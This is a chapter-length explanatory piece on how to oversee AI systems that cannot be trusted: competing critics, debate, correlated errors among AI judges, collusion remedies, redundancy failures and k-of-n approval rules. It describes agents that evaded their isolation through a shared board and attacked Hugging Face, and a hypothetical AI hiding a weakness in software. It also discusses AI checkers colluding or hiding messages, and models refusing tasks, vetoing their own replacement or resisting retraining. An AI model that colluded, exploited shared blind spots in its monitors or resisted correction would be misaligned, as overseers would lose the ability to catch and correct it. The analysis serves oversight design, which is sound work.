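A challenger who obtains all the records still has to read them. The three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could not read theirs, so they relied on an OpenAI model that some of the attacking agents had also run on. Other overseers will face the same problem as AI systems produce more work than people can review, some of it too difficult for people to judge. Overseers can use other AI systems to check this work, but a checker may share the faults of the system it checks, or cooperate with it, so adding checkers does not automatically make the result more trustworthy.

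### Trustworthy answers from untrusted systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people can get reliable results from AI systems they do not trust. He first set out the argument in a 2019 technical report and returned to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Drexler thinks people can divide a large task among many systems, so nobody needs to build the single entity, either loyal or dangerous, that people often picture as advanced AI. Some systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find problems in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and further systems monitor the work and report to people.

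The usual objection is that very capable systems would all collude against the people using them. Drexler replies that collusion depends on circumstances, most of which the designers control.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Only a few have to cooperate | Many have to cooperate |
| Defectors | The plan works without everyone | One defector ruins the plan |
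| Similarity | The systems share a history and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information passes through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | The systems decide repeatedly and see each other's choices | Each decision stands alone and others see little of it |
| Knowledge | All of them know these circumstances | They lack shared knowledge of the situation |

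Suppose an AI system designs software for a power grid and hides a weakness in it. Ten other systems review the design separately, without knowing who made it or who else is reviewing it. Each earns a reward for any flaw it reports that testing confirms. The weakness survives only if every reviewer that notices it keeps quiet. They have no way to agree to do so, and a reviewer that keeps quiet gives up a reward that another may collect. The trust assumption is that at least one reviewer can see the flaw and prefers the reward to silence, even if none of the ten is honest.

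Drexler also recommends using fixed models with no memory of earlier cases. This removes the long relationships that, in Tirole's account, let a supervisor and an agent return each other's favours. Developers have practical reasons to build systems this way, since competing proposals and independent critics improve answers.

His argument is strongest for systems that only answer questions, because a designer can control what they read and whom they can contact. Agents with access to tools and networks are harder to separate. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, but they found a shared message board. Having many agents was no protection either, because a small minority was enough to carry out the attack on Hugging Face.

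### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is a structured competition between AI systems, proposed in 2018 by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI. Two systems defend opposing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best strategy.

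The judge may need to check only a small part of the argument. Suppose one system claims to have added up a million entries in a ledger, and the other says the total is wrong. The second system asks for the subtotal of each half and picks the one it disputes. After 20 rounds of halving, the dispute concerns a single entry, which the judge can look up. Many real arguments do not divide so neatly. A dishonest system can build a long argument that contains an error somewhere, and its opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step.

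Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they answered without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks. It consistently worked better than having one AI system argue for an answer it had been assigned. But it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. On other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the results were mixed.

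A weak judge also does worse as the gap in ability grows. Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT measured this in 2025 using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger player would expect to win about ten games in eleven, the overseer succeeded 52 per cent of the time in debates but only 10 per cent of the time when it had to catch a backdoor, a weakness deliberately hidden in code. Catching backdoors is closer to what an overseer of a deceptive system would have to do.

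Debate is promising when one side holds evidence that the judge cannot see, as is usually the case when an outsider evaluates an AI company. But it depends on at least one debater knowing the truth. If both are copies of the same model and share a false belief, neither will challenge it.

### When every checker misses the same thing

Suppose that each of three AI checkers misses 10 per cent of violations, and that an alarm from any one of them is enough to start an investigation. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same violation only 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that a shared flaw blinds all three in 5 per cent of cases, while each still misses 10 per cent overall. In the remaining 95 per cent of cases, each checker misses about 5.3 per cent. The chance that all three miss a violation is then:

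0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

With a shared blind spot, the checkers jointly miss about 5 per cent, fifty times as many as before. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness. Ten checkers with the same blind spot would still miss about 5 per cent, and so would three checkers that made fewer separate mistakes. Halving the blind spot would halve the joint failures. The same arithmetic applies to auditors paid by the same company.

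Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. The method assumes that teams working apart will make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a large test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

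The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and in the researchers' preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot 180 degrees. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer also had several shared faults.

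One explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Another is that testing removes the unusual mistakes first and leaves the common ones. The second is worrying for AI because developers test their models heavily, often on the same public benchmarks, so the remaining faults could be the ones that everybody's tests miss.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers who wrote it had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticized the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later research found that several versions can still give useful gains without being fully independent. That paper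 also lists gaps in the specification as a common source of shared faults. AI checkers that all work from the same written rules would have the same weakness, even if their makers had nothing else in common.

Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that compared two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. An AI overseer could likewise pause an action when two checkers disagree. This is safer than a vote, but it does not protect against both checkers wrongly approving.

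### How often language models err together

Several studies have measured whether language models make the same mistakes. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both be wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent by chance. The measure compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could be:

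similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the results match on 91 per cent of questions, the similarity is 0.5. The researchers' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

The researchers compared the mistakes of 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. They also had nine models grade written answers from other models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked a much smaller Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 per cent of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate,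 scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41. An auditor who uses one model to grade another should therefore expect some bias towards similar models. The researchers measured similarity only with multiple-choice questions, and they could not show that similarity caused the higher marks.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. In one set of 71 models, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, regardless of who built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions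 they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But how often errors are shared matters more to an overseer than why they are shared.

Two 2026 studies translate shared errors into a number of independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges held only about two votes' worth of independent information and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested newer models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The average correlation between the errors of leading judges from different companies was 0.42, slightly higher than the 0.40 between several of Google's Gemini models. A standard formula shows what this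 does to a panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.42, six judges are worth about 1.9 independent votes, close to the 1.88 that the study reports. A hundred judges would be worth only 2.3.

Adding five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to the six leading ones raised the panel from 1.88 effective votes to 3.83, and from 1.96 to 3.11 on a second dataset, about safety. Models from different groups shared fewer errors than models from the same group. The more independent evidence did not always make the majority more accurate, because a weaker judge can outvote a better one. This matters less if any single checker can trigger an investigation, since adding a weaker checker can then increase the number of violations caught but not reduce it, though it also leads to more false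 alarms.

Overseers can also look for errors without knowing the right answers by asking a model related questions and checking whether its answers contradict each other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that if several models share an error and answer consistently with it, there is no contradiction to find. So overseers still need some cases where they know the truth, such as planted violations, to measure how often all their checkers fail together.

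These studies may understate the danger, because they measure mistakes on ordinary questions rather than ones designed to fool the whole panel. A system trying to hide a violation would look for something that all the checkers miss. If it succeeded, the 5 per cent of cases in the example above could include nearly all of its violations. Overseers should therefore keep the checkers' exact methods from the systems being checked, and use some evidence that doesn't come from a language model, such as records of computing power.

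### Collusion and its remedies

Two AI checkers may approve the same bad plan because they learned from similar data and make the same errors, or because one signalled to the other. The second case is collusion, which is secret cooperation between parties that are meant to check each other, and from outside it can look the same as a shared error. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can collude. In one simulation, pricing programs learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. Other research found that language models could hide information in ordinary-looking text. The paper then examines which of the rules that people use against cartels and corrupt officials could work for AI.

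Using separate suppliers is the simplest of these rules. Agents built on the same model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without discussing it. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment in which collusion among language models fell when there were more agents and they ran on different algorithms. Separate suppliers also prevent one company from planting the same hidden loyalty in the system and its checker. They help less with unintentional mistakes, because leading models from different companies make similar errors.

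Limiting communication between AI checkers can discourage collusion, as sealed bidding does in auctions. In an open auction, members of a cartel can see who breaks their secret agreement and punish them, but sealed bids let a member cheat unnoticed. Similarly, an AI checker could submit its verdict before seeing any others, and exchange only the information its task requires. Designers can also give each checker a different part of the evidence, which makes it hard for one to tell whether another is keeping to an agreement. The drawback is that honest checkers may need to combine what they know to recognise a violation.

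Rewards for reporting a cartel turn its members against each other. When the European Commission investigated truck makers for fixing prices, it spared MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion because MAN had revealed the cartel. An AI platform could also reward the first system that reports a secret agreement and penalise the others. Drexler's competing critics have a similar incentive.

It is less clear what counts as a reward for an AI system. A bonus can shape a model's behaviour during training, but after training, a promised reward works only if training has led the model to pursue it. Penalties are also weak, because a developer can copy a model, change it slightly and release it under a new name, and a bad record may not carry over to the new version. Systems might also make false reports about rivals, or take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the reward. Somebody has to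 verify each report, which is difficult if the evidence is one model's account of another's reasoning.

Rahman's planted violations could help here, and they are easier to arrange than in a company audit because an overseer can mix thousands of artificial cases into an AI checker's work with little effort. The overseer should replace a checker that does not report them, whether it is incapable or unwilling. The cases have to look real, because a checker that recognises which ones are planted could report only those.

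An overseer could regularly change which AI systems check each other and which versions it uses. This rotation prevents the long pairings that make collusion easier. A successor model from the same developer may keep any hidden loyalty its predecessor had, so the rotation should include models from different developers.

Idowu and colleagues also want to separate oversight from operation, so that the team that trains agents to perform well does not decide how suspicious their behaviour must be before somebody investigates. In a typical arrangement, one AI system reads records of what others have done and passes worrying cases to people, who also examine a random sample. This can catch misbehaving agents even if the developer runs both the agents and the monitor, but the developer can then ignore or switch off an alarm about its own conduct. Checking the developer as well requires an outside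 body to run at least one monitor on records that the developer cannot edit.

The remedies can also interfere with each other. A checker that cannot communicate cannot report another checker, so each one needs its own channel to a human overseer. Idowu and his co-authors found no design that prevents collusion in every setting, and most of their proposals have not yet been tested on real oversight.

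### When more guards make things worse

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could reduce security. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan sets out Sagan's three reasons and tests them in a computer simulation.

Sagan's first reason is that each new component can bring down the whole system. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire. Likewise, every new guard might help the attackers. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes examined. In 1984 two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's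 bodyguards assassinated her together, after officials had strengthened her protection mainly against outside attack.

The second reason is that people make less effort when they expect others to do the job. Before a US Army major shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an anti-terrorism task force each wrongly believed that the other was monitoring his emails to a suspected terrorist. The third reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported the first two reasons. Overcompensation did not cause a failure in the simulation, but it left the system more vulnerable to one.

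Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had assumed the size of these effects instead of measuring them. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84 per cent of attacks, four stop 76 per cent and six stop none. But if each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, six guards stop 91 per cent. Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can have two people present for every critical task, and that one traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five.

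An AI checker also needs access to logs, and perhaps to the weights, so each added checker is another system that could leak secrets or carry messages. The people in charge may make less effort when there are more checkers, even if the AI systems do not. A manager who knows that three monitors have approved an action may not look at it, and a developer with more monitors may feel able to release a riskier model. An overseer should add a checker only if it catches planted problems that the existing ones miss, and should name a person who remains responsible for each decision.

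### When nobody can judge the system

Human institutions can share a blind spot too. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that many political checks are independent only because the overseers understand roughly what they oversee. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint somebody else. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, these checks would weaken together, because officials could not follow its reasoning or assess its answers and so would not know when to impose a penalty.

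Rost's main case is a future superintelligent system with a formal role in government. In a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), he compares six existing arrangements for governing AI. The systems involved range from COMPAS, a simple statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, to advanced models that can recognise a test and change their behaviour. COMPAS's methods are secret, but an ordinary statistician could assess them if a court forced the company to disclose them. Disclosure helps much less with the advanced models. Rost made all the ratings himself and offers this pattern as a hypothesis. Some of the weakest institutions governed the most advanced models, so he could not tell whether the technology or the institutions caused the problems.

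The argument applies to the overseers in earlier sections. An auditor, a regulator and a court may be legally separate and still rely on the same few specialists, or the same AI tools, to judge whether a model is deceptive. If those tools are wrong, all three can approve the model in good faith.

Rost acknowledges that several AI systems checking each other could change his analysis. Drexler would say that people can judge which of two systems has found a real flaw even if they couldn't find it themselves. This is plausible when a flaw is easy to demonstrate once pointed out, such as a bug that crashes a program. It is much less certain for questions such as whether a model will remain loyal in ten years. An inspector can also count chips or cut off power without understanding the model's reasoning, so these checks could still work if the others failed.

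### A model that refuses

An AI system can also check its developer by refusing an order. Soldiers and officials have often refused orders, and Forethought's researchers fear that replacing them with obedient AI would remove an obstacle to a coup. In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", agents that refuse to break important laws even when their principal tells them to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey their principal and try to avoid getting caught. They argue that such refusal is especially important for agents that exercise government power.

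Published rules for models take a similar approach. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life.

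These rules protect the public only if the models follow them. The developer writes the rules, trains the model on them and could train another version without them. A secret loyalty would in effect be a hidden exception to the rules. Anthropic said in January that its constitution covered its general-access models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. Outsiders therefore need to test specialised and internal models as well as general-access ones.

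The law is also an imperfect guide. Leaders who have packed the courts and legislature, as Davidson described happening in Venezuela, can make a seizure of power legal. An AI system that followed every new law would help them. One that relied on its own idea of legitimacy might resist, but it might also refuse to serve an elected government whose policies it misjudged.

A serious objection to letting models refuse orders is that it gives them a veto, although nobody has been able to verify their motives. A model could decline to help with its own replacement and claim to be acting on principle. Models could also refuse by mistake. If a government's AI systems handled a million lawful requests a day and wrongly refused one in 10,000, they would block 100 a day. Soldiers decide separately whether to refuse an order, but thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once.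 An argument that tricks one copy into obeying an unlawful order will probably trick the rest too.

The usual reply is that the model may decline a task and give its reasons, but may not sabotage the work, deceive anyone or take control to prevent the outcome it fears. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude may object openly but should not resist legitimate attempts to shut it down or retrain it. If the model refuses wrongly, people can still do the task themselves or use another system.

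How well an AI system's refusal works as a check depends on whether people can still get the work done another way. If AI systems have replaced most of the staff, nobody may be able to take over quickly. In an emergency, a refusal can do as much harm as an action. For example, an air-defence system that refuses to fire may decide a battle. Governments should therefore keep enough trained people, and systems from more than one supplier, to continue essential work after a refusal.

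Refusal alone may also be too weak to stop a coup. Davidson warned that a tenth of the military systems might be enough to carry out a coup if the rest did nothing, and a system that is only allowed to refuse will do nothing. It would be more useful if it could also report an unlawful order to a court or legislature through a channel set up in advance. The recipients would still have to verify the report and decide how to respond.

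Retraining is the hardest problem. If a model accepts any change its developer makes, a dishonest executive can train it to follow an order it would have refused. But a model that resists retraining cannot be corrected if its values are wrong. The model cannot safely judge for itself which changes are legitimate. It is better for the model to accept retraining and for the developer to need other parties' consent to change the rules on refusal.

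## How many must agree, and who may refuse

If a developer needs other parties' consent before it releases a model or changes the model's rules, somebody has to decide how many must agree. Under k-of-n approval, an action goes ahead when at least k of n keyholders consent. A keyholder is anyone whose consent counts, such as an auditor, a regulator or a company director. Raising k makes it harder for keyholders to approve something harmful but easier for them to block something useful.

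### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose an action needs approval from k of n keyholders. Suppose also that honest keyholders never approve a harmful action and corrupt ones always do. A harmful action then needs k corrupt keyholders. A good action fails if n − k + 1 keyholders refuse, because fewer than k are left to approve it. With five keyholders and k = 3, it takes three people to approve a harmful action or to block a good one.

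Suppose also that each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are corrupt is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

If each keyholder also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a good action, counted separately, the same calculation gives the chance that three or more refuse it. Changing k makes one error rarer and the other more common.

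| Approvals needed | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best k depends on how much damage each error does and how often people propose harmful actions. Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful. Requiring four approvals is better than requiring three if approving a harmful proposal does more than 81 times as much damage as blocking a good one. Requiring five is better than requiring four only if it does more than 6,561 times as much. A release that might help someone make a biological weapon could meet that threshold, but a minor chatbot update would not, so a single k is unlikely to suit every decision.

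These figures change a great deal if the keyholders are not independent. Suppose the same minister appoints all five and has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting all of them at once, while each is still corrupt 10 per cent of the time overall. A harmful action then gets through 5.1 per cent of the time if three approvals are needed, and 5.0 per cent if all five are. Requiring all five therefore adds almost no protection, but it blocks 41 per cent of good actions if wrongful refusals are still independent.

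Adding a different kind of keyholder helps more than raising k, as with AI checkers that share a blind spot. Suppose the minister does not appoint the sixth keyholder, whose consent is always necessary. If that keyholder had an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, harmful approvals would fall to about 0.5 per cent. But this keyholder alone would wrongly block one good action in ten.

Keyholders may also refuse together, for instance when all five are waiting for the same late test result. With a 5 per cent chance of a shared refusal, three-of-five approval blocks 5.1 per cent of good actions instead of 0.9 per cent. Unanimity blocks 28 per cent instead of 41 per cent, because the same number of refusals is spread over fewer proposals.

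### What agreement costs

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) asked which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the later votes would be about. Their answer was the rule with the lowest total of two costs. External costs are the harm a person expects from other people's decisions. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can refuse. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity.

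At one extreme, any single person can order the whole group to act. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can have a road repaired at public expense. Each resident pays only a small share of the bill for repairs to their own street, so the town spends far too much on roads. AI releases pose a similar problem when no outsider can refuse them, because the developer gets most of the profit and other people bear much of the risk.

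At the other extreme, everyone has to agree, so each person controls something the others need and can hold out for most of the benefit. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock explain that this problem shrinks quickly once a rule requires less than unanimity, because the others can turn to someone else if one person asks for too much. Needing any three of five keyholders is therefore very different from needing all of a fixed group of three. Using the same 10 per cent figures, the fixed group would approve fewer harmful actions (0.1 per cent instead of 0.9), but it would block 27 per cent of good ones.

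Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority. Where a decision could severely harm an individual, they expect people to insist on near-unanimity and accept the delay. They also point out that members of a deeply divided group both fear each other's decisions and find it hard to agree. This fairly describes the United States and China negotiating over AI.

Their argument assumes that people choosing a rule cannot predict which side they will be on. An AI developer knows it will nearly always be the one asking for permission, so it has an incentive to press for a low threshold, k, whatever the risk. That is a good reason not to let developers set the threshold.

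### Who can prevent a change

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Changing a law takes a vote in parliament in Greece, while in the United States it normally takes the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis finds that change generally becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their aims diverge. A review from the Independent Institute notes that Buchanan and Tullock had already argued that change becomes harder when more parties must agree.

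Suppose developers have to test a model for two months before releasing it, and a new rule needs the consent of both a developer and a regulator. The developer wants three months and the regulator wants eight, and each prefers whatever is closest to its ideal. Any period between two and four months would suit both better than the current rule. Requiring the consent of an auditor who wants five months makes no difference, because the auditor also prefers everything in that range to two months. But if a rival company that wants one month must also agree, no change is possible.

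In Tsebelis's terms, the other two have "absorbed" the auditor, but an auditor like this may still be worth having. His theory starts from what the veto players want, whereas the arithmetic of corrupt keyholders starts from the chance that somebody has bribed or captured them. An auditor who normally agrees with the regulator could still refuse a harmful release after somebody had bribed the regulator.

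Europe moved in the other direction. By custom, national governments in the Council of Ministers had decided unanimously. The Single European Act of 1987 let a qualified majority decide many matters, and Tsebelis credits this change with hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years. The governments had also committed themselves to creating that market, so the voting rule may not be the only cause.

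Power also depends on who makes the proposals. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) explains that a party making a take-it-or-leave-it offer can pick the outcome it likes best among those the others will accept. In AI, the developer usually makes the offer, deciding which model to submit, when, and with what safeguards. If keyholders can only accept or refuse, the developer can offer the least safety they will tolerate. Keyholders have more influence over a release if they can approve it with conditions, such as a limit on the number of users.

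### When the status quo is dangerous

Tsebelis does not regard resistance to change as good or bad in itself. It is useful when the status quo is worth protecting, as with established civil rights, and harmful when the status quo is bad or a sudden shock requires a response. An unreleased model in secure storage is a fairly safe status quo. If the keyholders cannot agree, the model stays there, and the public misses any benefits it would have brought.

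If stopping a system that is already causing harm takes many votes, each extra veto player adds to the danger. OpenAI's agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to their shared board in roughly five days, so a committee with 30 days to agree on stopping them would have acted far too late. If a running system has a 2 per cent chance each day of causing serious damage, the chance of such damage over 30 days is 45 per cent.

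Old rules can become dangerous too. If models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a testing rule that takes a year to revise now falls as far behind as one that took two years used to.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an international agreement under which AI chips would follow a common set of rules. In the agreement's basic form, every major state has to sign each new rule, so any of them can veto a safeguard rather than a release. The state most willing to take risks then decides how strict the rules are, because nothing stricter can pass without its signature. Adding more states would generally make the rules laxer.

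Unanimity therefore protects people from the group's actions but not from its failure to act. Buchanan and Tullock count such a failure as a cost in *The Rule of Unanimity* because it leaves in place a harm that joint action could have removed.

### Choosing what happens by default

The rules must also cover what happens when a keyholder does not answer. "The Costs of Decision-Making" describes towns where a change in how an owner may use a property fails if 20 per cent of neighbouring owners object. Owners who say nothing count as agreeing. The applicant does not have to chase every neighbour, but the rule works only if anyone with a serious objection hears about the plan in time.

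In the three-of-five example, suppose each keyholder has a further 20 per cent chance of not answering by the deadline. Counting silence as no raises the share of good actions that fail from 0.9 to 16 per cent, while counting it as yes raises the share of harmful actions that go ahead by the same amount. Silence should therefore mean no for a release that could do serious damage, with substitutes available for absent keyholders, but it could mean yes for a small security fix.

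The burden of proof has a similar effect when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests leave a 20 per cent chance that a model could help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. The release fails if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but goes ahead if an objector has to show that it is dangerous. The developer holds most of the evidence and could withhold it, so the developer should normally have to justify a risky release. For a low-risk change, asking the objector to produce evidence would avoid much needless delay.

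Permission can also expire, so that continuing requires a new decision. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, each set of rules might last three months, after which the chips would lock unless they received an update. This would keep everyone on the latest rules, but it would also mean that a state refusing to sign an update would shut down everybody's chips instead of leaving the old rules in force. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable its rivals' chips.

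Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules, while new rules would still need everyone's consent. With only three states, two could still threaten to withhold an extension from the third. Another option is a restrictive fallback that allows ordinary use of AI to continue but prevents the development of more advanced models. They expect this to be very hard to build into the first versions of the technology. They also discuss a ratchet, under which the rules could only become more permissive. Chip owners would like the certainty, but nobody could add a safeguard after discovering a new danger.

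An override lets a larger majority defeat a refusal. In the United States, two-thirds of each house of Congress can pass a law despite the president's veto. For AI, one of five keyholders might be able to delay a release for 30 days, after which the other four could approve it together. This would give the objector time to point out something the others had missed. Four captured keyholders could still approve a harmful release, so the delay should be long enough for the objector to alert a court or the public.

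Stopping a system should usually take fewer votes than starting it, because a needless pause tends to do less damage than a dangerous system left running. If any two of five keyholders can order a pause, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing to act when it should, a necessary pause fails to happen 0.05 per cent of the time. If each also has a 10 per cent chance of calling for a needless pause, the system stops unnecessarily 8.1 per cent of the time. Allowing any one keyholder to stop it would raise the rate of needless pauses to 41 per cent.

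A pause also needs an end date, or two keyholders could turn it into a ban. It might lapse after a week unless three keyholders extend it. A dangerous system could then restart because the keyholders were slow, so the full group should have to meet before the week is over.

### Counting breadth of support

A k-of-n rule gives every keyholder an equal vote. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a way of also counting how strongly people feel without letting the richest decide. Their model covers AI agents that affect a defined community, such as one that manages a city's electricity grid. Each member can spend a special currency for or against letting the agent run for the next period. The strength of each side is:

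strength = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

where each *c* is one person's contribution. Five supporters who contribute 4 each have a strength of (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One objector who contributes 36 has a strength of 6² = 36. The supporters win by a wide margin, although they contributed only 20 between them.

The agent may start if it falls within certified safety limits and its support both reaches a quorum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. It then receives computing time, which increases with support up to a ceiling that no vote can raise. If the agent doesn't get permission, contributors get their money back.

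An agent needs a smaller margin of support to keep running than to start. Chandra and colleagues call this gap "safety-tilted" because starting takes more support. The gap also stops the agent from switching on and off with every small shift in opinion, but it lets an agent keep running with too little support to start. Using the higher margin for both decisions would make the agent easier to stop.

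Their main theorem says when people acting in their own interests will give the agent permission to start. Let Φ⁺ be the strength of the supporters if each contributed the full amount that the agent is worth to them, after subtracting a bonus for contributing early. Let Φ⁻ be the same figure for the people it harms. With a quorum of *H* and a starting margin of *κ*, the agent starts exactly when:

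Φ⁺ ≥ *H* and Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ ≥ *κ*

If the margin is too small, the people harmed could stop the agent by all contributing their full amounts, so an outcome in which the agent starts would not last. If the margin is large enough, the supporters can reach it without contributing more than the agent is worth to them. Each side's strength is its total stake multiplied by its effective number of members, which is highest when everyone has an equal stake and falls to one when a single person holds the whole stake.

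The theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

- Everyone knows how much everyone else stands to gain or lose.
- People are willing to contribute up to their true stake. The paper takes this from earlier work on crowdfunding and does not prove it again.
- A supporter's contribution and early bonus together never exceed what the agent is worth to that supporter. Otherwise the supporter might prefer the vote to fail and collect the bonus.
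- Rewards for accurate predictions do not affect how people contribute, and only people with a verified injury receive compensation.
- The agent is within its safety limits, and the starting margin releases enough computing power to run it.
- Of the many possible outcomes, the group reaches one that no coalition would want to change.

Even if all of this holds, the result may not be good. If the contributions in the example match what people have at stake, the agent goes ahead even though it does 36 units of harm and only 20 of good. Giving weight to breadth prevents one rich person from controlling the vote, but it also lets a mildly interested majority overrule someone who would suffer badly. Compensation might help if somebody can verify the harm.

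People can also gain voting strength under the formula by splitting their money. If the objector secretly gave 4 units to each of nine friends, their combined strength would be (9 × 2)² = 324, enough to defeat the supporters. Checking that the nine are real people would not reveal the arrangement. Chandra and colleagues leave both fake identities and collusion to other safeguards. They also have the deployer, the company running the agent, commit to the quorum and margins before the vote. An independent body should choose these figures, since the deployer could otherwise pick ones it expected to meet.

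*Resourced Authority* excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, and rates consumer chatbots and military systems as poor fits. It is therefore little help in deciding whether to release a powerful general-purpose model. Its central unsolved problem is that a capable agent could influence the people who vote on it. An agent might behave especially well before each vote, or persuade voters that they depend on it. The safety ceiling would limit the damage, but the community would then rely mainly on whoever set the ceiling.

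### A veto over transfer and use

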